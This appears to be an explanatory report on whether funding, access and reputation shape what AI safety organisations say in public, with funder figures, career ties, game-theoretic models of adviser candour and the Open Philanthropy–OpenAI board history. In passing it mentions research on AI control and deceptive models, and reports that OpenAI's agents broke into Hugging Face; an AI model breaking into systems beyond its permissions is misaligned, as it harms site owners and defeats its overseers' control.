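# How reputation and influence shape what AI safety organisations say in public

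## AI safety organisations and the people they depend on

AI safety organisations are nonprofits, institutes and campaign groups that work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They worry mainly about large-scale misuse, such as someone using AI to help make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that no human intended and people can no longer stop them. These organisations cannot pass laws or order a company to hold back a model, so they do research and try to persuade those who can. For this they need AI companies to give them access to the technology, policymakers to listen to them and donors to pay their staff. People inside and outside the field have long argued over whether depending on these groups changes what the organisations say in public.

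The companies that matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Each has its own safety researchers, some of whom came from the nonprofits.

### Kinds of organisation

Research institutes do technical research. Redwood Research, for example, studies "AI control", the problem of getting useful work safely out of a model that might be trying to deceive its users. Third-party evaluators test models and review the companies' safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether people could detect and contain them if they acted in ways nobody intended. Policy groups give governments research and advice, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does in Washington. Campaign groups address the public and legislators directly. The Future of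 Life Institute, for example, pays online creators to make material about loss of control over AI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders.

The boundaries between kinds of organisation are loose. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter asking the leaders of the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. The Future of Life Institute and the campaigners of Encode AI signed it, but so did FAR.AI, a research institute, and general consumer bodies such as Consumer Reports. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Letters like this one are evidence against the claim that the whole field is timid.

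### What the companies supply

*Access* means being able to use a company's models, talk to its staff, meet a policymaker, or get a funder's attention. Companies have almost complete control over access to their models and staff, since they run their most capable systems on their own computers and don't release some of them to the public at all.

An outside group can refuse an AI company's money far more easily than it can do without the company's cooperation. METR takes no money from AI companies and turns away donations from employees of the leading ones. But it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. METR describes the free tokens as "significant". It also tells donors in *Why donate?* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part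 in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the companies might slip out of their developers' control.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and older industries. The market for such work will probably grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

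Companies also hold the data. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, including Redwood Research, to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes statistics on AI progress, has closer business ties to the companies. On its *Funders* page, it lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, with OpenAI. It says that it considers editorial independence, among other things, when deciding whom to work with.

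Safety organisations also influence AI companies. METR developed an early version of the idea behind the *responsible scaling policy*, which is an AI company's own published rules on which safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models. Many developers have since adopted such policies. This is a success for an evaluator, and it also gives METR a reason to maintain a working relationship with the companies that have to carry out the policies.

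### What policymakers supply

Officials get far more requests for their time than they can grant, and reputation counts for a good deal in whom they choose to hear. *Reputation* here means whether those who can help or refuse a person or organisation think them accurate, serious and safe to be seen with.

AI safety organisations had at least two opportunities for this sort of access in September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a closed bipartisan session on 16 September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra of METR. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a public hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR published its president's statement as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, the chief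 executive of Apollo Research, described his own appearance in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), where he cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development. Outsiders cannot produce such a number, so even a warning to lawmakers may depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

Advisory posts bring organisations closer to government decisions. METR belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency NIST and to California's cybersecurity task force, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. CSET went further and supplied staff to the White House. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022, and recruited Benjamin Buchanan, another senior figure at CSET, to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show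 how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and think tanks.

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding at the time. Senator Ted Cruz saw appointments like Buchanan's as a way for donors and large AI companies to steer policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show who paid whom and who worked where, but they do not show that the money changed anyone's views at CSET.

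### What funders supply

AI safety organisations get most of their budget from a few donors. Manifund, itself a small funder, lists thirteen of them. Their giving adds up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for about 72 per cent of the 2025 total and about 54 per cent of the 2026 total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
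|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

These are estimates, and Manifund warns that some money is counted twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds an organisation that then makes its own grants. The list also leaves out government funding and the companies' spending on their own safety teams. Figures from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, are consistent with these estimates, though they cover a somewhat different set of grants. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, the head of its AI grantmaking puts its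 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Funding has diversified less healthily than the fall in Coefficient's share from 72 to 54 per cent suggests. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be about 62 per cent. The Foundation, the field's biggest new source of money, is a nonprofit whose wealth comes from a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies the field exists to watch. The $250 million figure for its grants is also a guess, because by 1 November the Foundation had not published the list of AI grants it mentioned in June.

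Coefficient's own money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons. He was an early investor in Anthropic too. The Washington Examiner reports that he moved that stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

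A single organisation's funding can be more concentrated than the field's. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI states an amount, in a list that covers donations of $70,000 or more. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, and it named five principal supporters. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Open Philanthropy's public grants database, lists a single grant to FAR.AI in September 2025, worth $28.7 million over three years. FAR.AI could hardly carry out the same plans on the other four supporters' money alone.

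Dependence on one funder is common but not universal. METR's published list of donors includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), several large foundations and individual technology founders, but not Coefficient Giving. This variation offers a way to test for influence. If Coefficient Giving's preferences shape what organisations say, the effect should be stronger at Epoch than at METR.

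### A small and mobile field

Charities in other fields also rely on big donors and official goodwill, but AI safety organisations are unusually exposed because each kind of support comes from so few people, and those people often know one another.

New donors have been slow to arrive. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders were all long established. More may come. Stan reported a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. For now, a group that wants to diversify its funding will find it difficult. Muehlhauser (2026), writing from inside Coefficient, said in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's own. He also expected one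 newly hired grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up decisions in a field that believes it is short of time, but it also means that an organisation's future can depend on its standing with two people.

Some of the smaller funders rely on the judgement of applicants' peers. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked nine outside organisations, including FAR.AI, for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to Manifund, SFF also withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth in October 2026 over public statements that it called "contrary to the values of SFF". Any funder may withdraw a grant over such statements, and one withdrawal is little evidence of whether grantees soften ordinary views on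 AI risk, though other applicants will have noticed it.

People also move between funders, AI developers and safety organisations. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its responsible scaling policy. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) broke the news of the hire. Karnofsky is married to Amodei and had been a roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, wrote about AI risk there for more than six years, and then left to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Michael Belinsky ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a science funder, until he moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy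 before METR.

People leave the companies too. Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In his remarks to the Senate hearing, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it and partly to speak more freely.

Many of these people trained together. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, had taken 446 fellows in four years when it published *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as METR, Redwood, Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A young researcher who criticises a company may be criticising the employer of a flatmate or former mentor, or the company they will work for next year.

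An Anthropic employee with shares in the company, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said that the shares hardly affected their judgement. They did admit to pressure from their social circle, their stable and high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know. Another commenter fairly objected that people do not see all of their own motives. This is one person's report, but most of the pressures they listed would remain if employees were banned from holding shares.

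### Three explanations for what they say

The *candour gap* is the difference between what a person or group believes about AI risk and what they tell a given audience. It can exist without a lie, as when someone tells a senator nothing false but leaves out their biggest worry. The gap is hard to measure because outsiders have to infer beliefs from private messages, anonymous surveys or what the same person tells someone else.

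The hearing of 30 September shows how hard it is to tell whether an organisation's need for access to AI companies affects what it says. Painter told the senators at the start that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Kokotajlo said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, and put the chance that the companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. METR needs the companies' cooperation, while Kokotajlo has left the one he worked for. But METR would probably talk about measurements whoever paid for them, because measurement is its work, and it states on its own website that humanity could lose control of AI systems. The difference in tone is therefore weak evidence that the need for access shapes what METR says.

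This section uses cases from 2017 to 2026 to examine whether dependence on companies, policymakers and funders changes what AI safety organisations say in public, and in which direction. People may soften their warnings to protect their access, grants and reputations, in which case they would be blunter in private or after leaving a job. Alternatively, they may exaggerate the danger because alarm attracts donors, journalists and invitations to testify. Their public warnings would then be more severe than their private beliefs.

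Or the speakers may believe different things, in which case each of them should say much the same thing to every audience. But donors often back people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged after describing CSET's ties at length. So even if every speaker is sincere, the donors' opinions will get more of a hearing than they would have had without the money.

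## How the wish for influence can change what an organisation says

Dependence on companies, policymakers and funders could change what AI safety organisations say in at least six ways. Each should leave different evidence, and some do not require anyone to be dishonest.

### Six mechanisms and their traces

Contract terms are the easiest to check because a journalist or a court can read the contract, and nobody has to guess what the signatory believed. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids a person from criticising a company. A company might ask for one when someone joins, leaves or gets access to its models. One sign of such a clause is that people talk freely about other companies but stay silent about that one. Their silence should end when the company releases them from the clause.

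*Self-censorship* means leaving out or softening a belief for fear of the consequences of saying it. It can happen without anyone asking for it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a first-hand example in *What just happened?* (2026). He reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few posts to discuss the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the field would alienate OpenAI. He is recalling this motive years later, in an essay that it supports, but it is unflattering and he had little reason to invent it.

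Self-censorship should produce a candour gap, but the gap can also close because the person's private belief changes. Jan Kulveit, who works at ACS, a small research group in Prague, argued in a comment on Ngo's essay that people rarely do harm knowingly for money or status. Instead, he said, their beliefs shift until the rewarded action seems harmless or even helpful. Such a person is sincere, and the only trace is a change of opinion soon after a change of job or funder, which would look much the same if they had learned something new in the job.

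Funders and employers can also change what a field says without anyone changing their words, by choosing whom to hire, fund or invite. This is called *selection*, and it matters most where many people compete for few places. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Suppose applicants to a programme like this are evenly split between two outlooks, and it admits 6 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of the other. The new intake will split 60 to 40, but no rejected applicant could detect the difference in odds. There is no evidence that MATS has such a preference. To find one, a researcher would have to compare the opinions of equally able applicants whom a programme or funder accepted and rejected, and funders rarely publish their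 rejections.

Tailoring means choosing which true things to tell which audience. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI recalls in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that others advised the group to talk to lawmakers about "current issues" instead of extinction. People usually justify such advice by citing the *Overton window*, the range of positions that an audience treats as respectable at a given time. Tailoring is fairly easy to detect by comparing an organisation's testimony with its blog posts and fundraising letters from the same month. Some differences are innocent, since a witness with five minutes has to leave most things out. It is more suspicious when a speaker leaves out their main worry for one audience.

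Organisations may also show drafts to allies, such as funders, partner organisations or friends at AI companies, who then ask for softer wording. Signs of this would be drafts blunter than the final text, long delays, and similar phrasing from groups that claim to be independent. But checking drafts with others also removes mistakes. Ngo circulated a draft of *What just happened?*, and his footnotes record a correction from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher whom the essay criticises. The published version was more than twice as long as the draft and more detailed. Agreeing a text with others doesn't always weaken it either. The letter to Senate leaders in September 2026 mentioned existential risk even though consumer bodies also signed it.

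The five mechanisms so far mostly encourage caution, though a funder could just as well favour alarm. Rewards for attention instead encourage exaggeration. If this were happening, public warnings would grow with press interest rather than with new evidence. Speakers can also gain attention for their history. Kulveit pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo became known for integrity by leaving OpenAI, while someone who had refused to join would struggle to get noticed at all.

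In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the AI safety groups in Washington as a handful of organisations that mostly share one narrow strand of tactical thinking. Selection, checking with allies or plain agreement could each produce that similarity. Uniform messages are therefore poor evidence for any one mechanism without further evidence such as a draft, a private message or a former employee's account.

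### Preference falsification

Self-censorship by individuals can mislead a whole group about its own opinions. The economist Timur Kuran studied this as *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition: the "selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure.

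Preference falsification can keep itself going because, as The Hindu explains, people decide whether to speak partly by guessing how popular their view is. For example, seven of the ten staff at a policy institute might privately want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. If each of the seven assumes that the others would find this absurd, they will all recommend better testing in meetings, and every meeting will reinforce their mistaken guess. An outsider who interviewed all ten on the record would report a consensus for testing, even though nobody had been threatened.

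A sudden change in what people say suggests that they had been withholding their views. If one respected colleague speaks up, or someone runs an anonymous survey, several people may appear to change their minds in a week, though they will have changed only what they say. A slow change that follows new evidence is a better sign that people have been persuaded.

### Morris's honest adviser

Kuran's speakers give in to social pressure, but Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that an adviser who doesn't care about approval may also hide the truth, so that she can be useful later. In the paper's example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action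 against her own judgement. Because she might do this, the policymaker learns little from her recommendation even when it is sincere.

The formal model has two rounds. In each round the world is in one of two equally likely states, which this report calls "dangerous" and "safe". The adviser gets a signal about the state that is right with probability γ, which lies between one half and one. She sends a message, the policymaker acts on it, and everyone then learns the true state. The policymaker believes with probability λ that she is honest, in which case she wants what he wants. Otherwise she is biased and wants him to act as if the world were dangerous, whatever the evidence.

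In the second round the adviser has no future to protect, so an honest one tells the truth. Her advice moves the policymaker more if he trusts her more, and this makes a good reputation worth having in the first round. In that round, in any equilibrium where messages carry information, biased advisers warn more often than honest ones. A warning is therefore evidence of bias. When honest advisers report truthfully, Bayes' rule gives an adviser's reputation after a warning that *proves correct*:

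λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)(γ + (1 − γ)ν))

Here ν is the probability that a biased adviser warns after seeing a reassuring signal. Since ν is above zero, the result is always below λ. Suppose the adviser starts with a reputation of 0.60, signals are right three-quarters of the time, and biased advisers always warn. A warning that proves right lowers her reputation to 0.53, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 0.27. A reassuring message raises her reputation to 1, even if the message proves wrong.

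An honest adviser who sees danger therefore has to weigh a better decision now against less influence later. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough compared with the present one, the first round of advice conveys no information, so the policymaker ignores every adviser. As honest advisers warn less, biased ones find that a warning loses them more influence and persuades less, so they no longer warn more than honest advisers do.

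This result is somewhat reassuring, because silence is guaranteed only when today's decision matters little compared with later ones. An adviser might sensibly keep quiet about a minor bill to save her credibility for a major one. The result is less reassuring for people who expect AI to become more important every year, because the next decision will always look bigger than the current one. Morris also studied a version with endless rounds and found cases where even a very patient, honest adviser can't communicate anything informative.

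Morris notes that the mathematics for a biased adviser also fits someone who shares the policymaker's goals but was certain from the start that the world was dangerous. The policymaker learns nothing from that person's warning, even though it is sincere, because the person would have given it anyway. The model fits AI well because many of those giving warnings reached their conclusions years before today's systems existed.

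### A worked example

A simplified version of Morris's model shows the size of the effect. Danger is real with probability 0.5. The policymaker thinks that 40 per cent of advisers are alarmists, who always warn, and that the rest know the truth. Unlike in Morris's model, nobody finds out whether the danger was real before the adviser next gives advice. This assumption is needed because Morris shows that perfectly informed advisers can stay honest if the truth soon comes out, since the policymaker can then treat anyone whose message proved wrong as biased. The assumption is reasonable for the long-term dangers of AI, but less so for a forecast about next year's models.

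Suppose that 60 of 100 advisers are honest and 40 are alarmists, who always warn. If the honest advisers report truthfully, 30 of them warn on average, which makes 70 warnings in total. The danger is real in 50 of those 70 cases, so a warning raises the policymaker's belief in danger from 0.50 to 0.71. But only 30 of the 70 warnings come from honest advisers, so a warning also lowers the policymaker's belief that the adviser is honest from 0.60 to 0.43. An all-clear raises that belief to 1, because only an honest adviser would give one. An adviser's reputation for honesty is therefore 0.57 lower after a warning than after an all-clear.

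Speaking therefore pays only if its present benefit exceeds the value of future influence times 0.57. Let the present benefit be 3.

| | 40% thought alarmists | 10% thought alarmists |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in danger after a warning | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Belief that the adviser is honest, before | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The same, after a warning | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| The same, after an all-clear | 1.00 | 1.00 |
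| Reputation lost by warning | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Cost if future influence is worth 4 | 2.3 (speaks) | 0.7 (speaks) |
| Cost if future influence is worth 10 | 5.7 (stays quiet) | 1.8 (speaks) |

If *a* is the share of advisers whom the policymaker thinks alarmist, the reputation lost is 2*a*/(1 + *a*). This loss rises steeply at first, so even a modest number of suspected alarmists makes an honest warning much more damaging to an adviser's reputation. The adviser in the table falls silent only because of what the policymaker thinks of other advisers, so one group's exaggeration can silence a group that never exaggerated.

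Silence can also sustain itself. Suppose honest advisers never warn and the policymaker knows it. Any warning then comes from alarmists, who would have warned anyway, so his belief in danger stays at 0.50. An honest adviser who warns him gains nothing today, and her reputation falls to zero. She does better to keep quiet even when future influence is worth only 4, although at that value she would warn if other honest advisers did. The same people with the same beliefs can therefore settle into either candour or silence, and one adviser acting alone can't end the silence.

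### What the model leaves out

The policymaker is the only audience in this example, but real organisations also have funders and journalists, some of whom reward warnings. When future influence is worth 10, the adviser stays quiet because the benefit of speaking, 3, is smaller than the loss, 5.7. A reward for warning above 2.7 makes up the difference, and she speaks. If she would also lose 3 by misleading the policymaker when there is no danger, a reward above 8.7 would lead her to warn even then. With a reward between those two figures, she tells the truth. Moderate rewards can therefore cancel out the pressure to keep quiet, while large ones produce false alarms. If everyone warns regardless of the danger, warnings again carry no information. We can't determine from the theory how large these rewards are in practice.

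Policymakers may also suspect advisers of the opposite bias, such as repeating what AI companies want to hear. Morris finds that if policymakers suspect both biases equally and advisers can send only two messages, honest advisers can always tell the truth. When there are more shades of opinion, advisers' messages bunch around moderate positions. The second result is more relevant to AI, where opinions range from "there is no risk" to "stop everything". Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether advisers held moderate beliefs or only expressed them.

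Some advisers also value telling the truth for its own sake. Morris expects them to distinguish themselves from biased advisers more easily, because they will accept a loss that others won't. This gives some support to a general policy of candour, which Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have defended.

Finally, the model covers judgements that the listener can't check. If an adviser can later prove what she saw, concern for her reputation gives her a reason to be honest. An evaluator that publishes its test results and methods therefore risks less than one that reports a hunch about extinction. One would expect organisations under this pressure to publish their measurements and keep their judgements to themselves. But, as with METR's testimony, an organisation that cares most about measurement would do the same.

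### Wanting to look accurate

Morris's adviser wants the policymaker to think she is unbiased. Experts also want to look well informed, and this desire distorts advice in a different way. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who is known to be impartial and whose audience will later compare her report with what happened. They show that she can almost never report everything she knows. In their main examples, she shades her report towards what the audience already expected, because people tend to see an extreme prediction as a sign of poor information.

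Their simplest case has two states and an expert who does not know how accurate she is. She will report truthfully only if the probability the audience initially gives the likelier state is no higher than her average accuracy. An expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, on average, can be honest about a danger that the audience thinks between 30 and 70 per cent likely. But if the audience puts it at 10 per cent, even after seeing a sign of danger she should put it at only 21 per cent. A reassuring report is still more likely to prove right, so she gives one, and the audience never hears about the sign.

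The direction of this distortion depends on the audience. An organisation that wants influence has reason to understate its concerns to sceptical officials, and to agree that things are dire when its audience already expects catastrophe, as at a conference of AI safety researchers. Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that experts exaggerate when they know their own ability and the audience expects them to state their overall belief honestly. These experts want to sound more certain than they are because better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

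*Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that an expert could credibly convey the direction of her information but not its intensity. For example, she could credibly say that AI is more dangerous than her audience thinks, but not how much more dangerous. This might be one reason public statements call the risk "substantial" without giving a number, though many signatories may not have an estimate.

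All these results assume that the audience eventually learns the truth, so they apply best to predictions about what AI systems will do in the next year or two. They apply much less well to predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

### Does the field seek power?

The worked example assumed that the policymaker was suspicious. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo suggests where such suspicion comes from. He first claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He does not accuse the community's members of selfishness, and he grants that nobody gets anything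 done without some power. But he thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because it judges actions by their consequences, feels unusual urgency and concentrates on elites.

Ngo's second claim is that outsiders resist such behaviour whatever the motive, since they can't easily tell an altruistic bid for power from a selfish one. As examples, he cites criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the growth of a movement to accelerate AI. His third claim is that the struggle for control over AI will become fiercer as more people see how valuable that control is. He recommends work that people will accept as legitimate, such as informing the public, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He also wants people to stop thinking it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome,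 because people who think this are tempted to control everybody else.

Organisations seek influence so that people will listen to their warnings, but Morris's model implies that seeking influence can increase the reputation they lose by giving a warning. If policymakers notice the pursuit of influence and come to suspect 40 per cent of advisers instead of 10, an organisation that gives a warning loses three times as much reputation.

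The argument has weak points. Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and commenters objected that his employer was seeking far more power than any safety group. His comparison with other advocacy groups rests on impressions, not measurements. When one commenter asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club or the Anti-Defamation League sought less power, he pointed to the features he thought set AI safety apart. A later reviewer of the post argued that the field could hardly have avoided a backlash, because American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent. If that is right, seeking power less openly would have gained the field little, although a reputation for seeking power would still make its warnings less credible.

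Two years later, Ngo went further in *What just happened?*, arguing that an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" had kept the field from holding AI companies to account, and that improving the world sometimes requires giving up money, prestige or power. Commenters on an earlier instalment of *What just happened?* debated whether fixed rules, such as never hiding one's views strategically, would help. One argued that people who judge only by consequences can always persuade themselves that the next compromise is justified, while a community that has publicly adopted a rule would find that rule harder to abandon. Another replied that people can choose convenient rules too, and that they disagree about what honesty requires. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that incentives were the main problem, arguing that people are very bad at strategy in general. He cited MIRI's former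 plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. If he is right, some statements that look like concessions made to keep access may just be mistakes.

*Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that the field failed because it was politically naive, and that withdrawing to improve its own norms would waste its best chance of getting laws passed. It proposes splitting the field into an intellectual arm, which can keep high standards of openness, and political and financial arms, which would promote that arm's conclusions to governments and investors in terms they care about. Tailoring the message would then be part of the official job of the political and financial arms. This might well work better than asking every researcher to be a lobbyist, but a legislator's staff could still read what the researchers publish and ask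 why the lobbyist left it out.

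## Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, and what followed

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group less than two years old. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to that time, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Grantees usually have more reason than donors to watch their words, but Open Philanthropy also had reason to, because it wanted a say in how OpenAI worked. The relationship broke down in November 2023, which allows a comparison of what Open Philanthropy and its grantees said about OpenAI before and after.

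### What the money was for

In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the web page explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and, with one other director, would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

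The page argued that a few companies and labs would probably matter far more than anyone else if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived within about 20 years. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best candidates. It also argued that being close to one of them would help safety researchers work there, make concern about AI risk more respectable, and give Open Philanthropy a part in later policy debates. The forecast about OpenAI's importance proved right.

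The page also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could therefore judge the conflict of interest, but two of the people best able to warn Open Philanthropy about OpenAI were its employees.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. Funders often allow this because it catches errors, but it also lets grantees ask for kinder wording. Open Philanthropy wrote on the page that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". OpenAI had by then said that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, so the second statement may simply have been true. Only an earlier draft could show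 whether the review softened the wording.

Open Philanthropy says in a footnote that it tries not to supply too much of any organisation's budget, because a dependent grantee may end up accountable mainly to its funder, whose feedback could then be "distortive". This did not worry Open Philanthropy in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had plenty of other money. The page does not mention the opposite danger, that a funder that values its board seat may hesitate to criticise the company.

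### Objections and a defence

Ben Hoffman's blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy got its seat mainly in exchange for its endorsement, not its $30 million grant. The grant was equal to only 3 per cent of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously recognition as a serious AI safety project. He worried mainly about newcomers, who a year later would see that the field's main funder supported OpenAI and had not spoken out about its problems, and would take this for a consensus.

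Commenters on the post objected that he had inferred a social bargain from little more than the size of the grant. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had little need for anyone's endorsement. Another noted that the $1 billion had been pledged, which did not mean OpenAI had the money.

In a companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that a second leading laboratory would push DeepMind into a race. Readers replied that Google and Facebook had started large AI research groups before OpenAI existed, and that DeepMind's victories at the board game Go had done far more to start a race in Asia. Hoffman also reported discussing OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk, none of whom would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as originally conceived was a good idea.

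If that is accurate, people in the field were already less candid about OpenAI in public than in private in 2017. Hoffman's evidence comes from his own acquaintances, though, and one reader told him publicly that OpenAI was "a massive boon". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since given a similar account. He recalls that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI, people he does not name told it that supporting OpenAI was crucial because DeepMind's chief executive was untrustworthy.

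Moskovitz defended the grant in a forum thread called *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and later its chief executive, would have liked Open Philanthropy to join but would not have minded a refusal, and was not selling a seat. Moskovitz also said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, though it is hard to prove what any one director changes. He thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, but that it would probably have had to raise money and set up its for-profit arm sooner.

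This is a reasonable answer to people who say that Open Philanthropy created a dangerous company, but a poor one to Hoffman, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely it was to value its association with Open Philanthropy. One commenter disagreed with Moskovitz and argued that the money did help, because AI research depends partly on luck and $30 million bought OpenAI more attempts.

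Moskovitz also wrote that he was not sure what he could share "for legal reasons". Directors learn confidential information and owe duties to the organisation they govern. A funder that takes a board seat therefore gives up some of its freedom to comment, even if nobody at the funder is afraid to speak.

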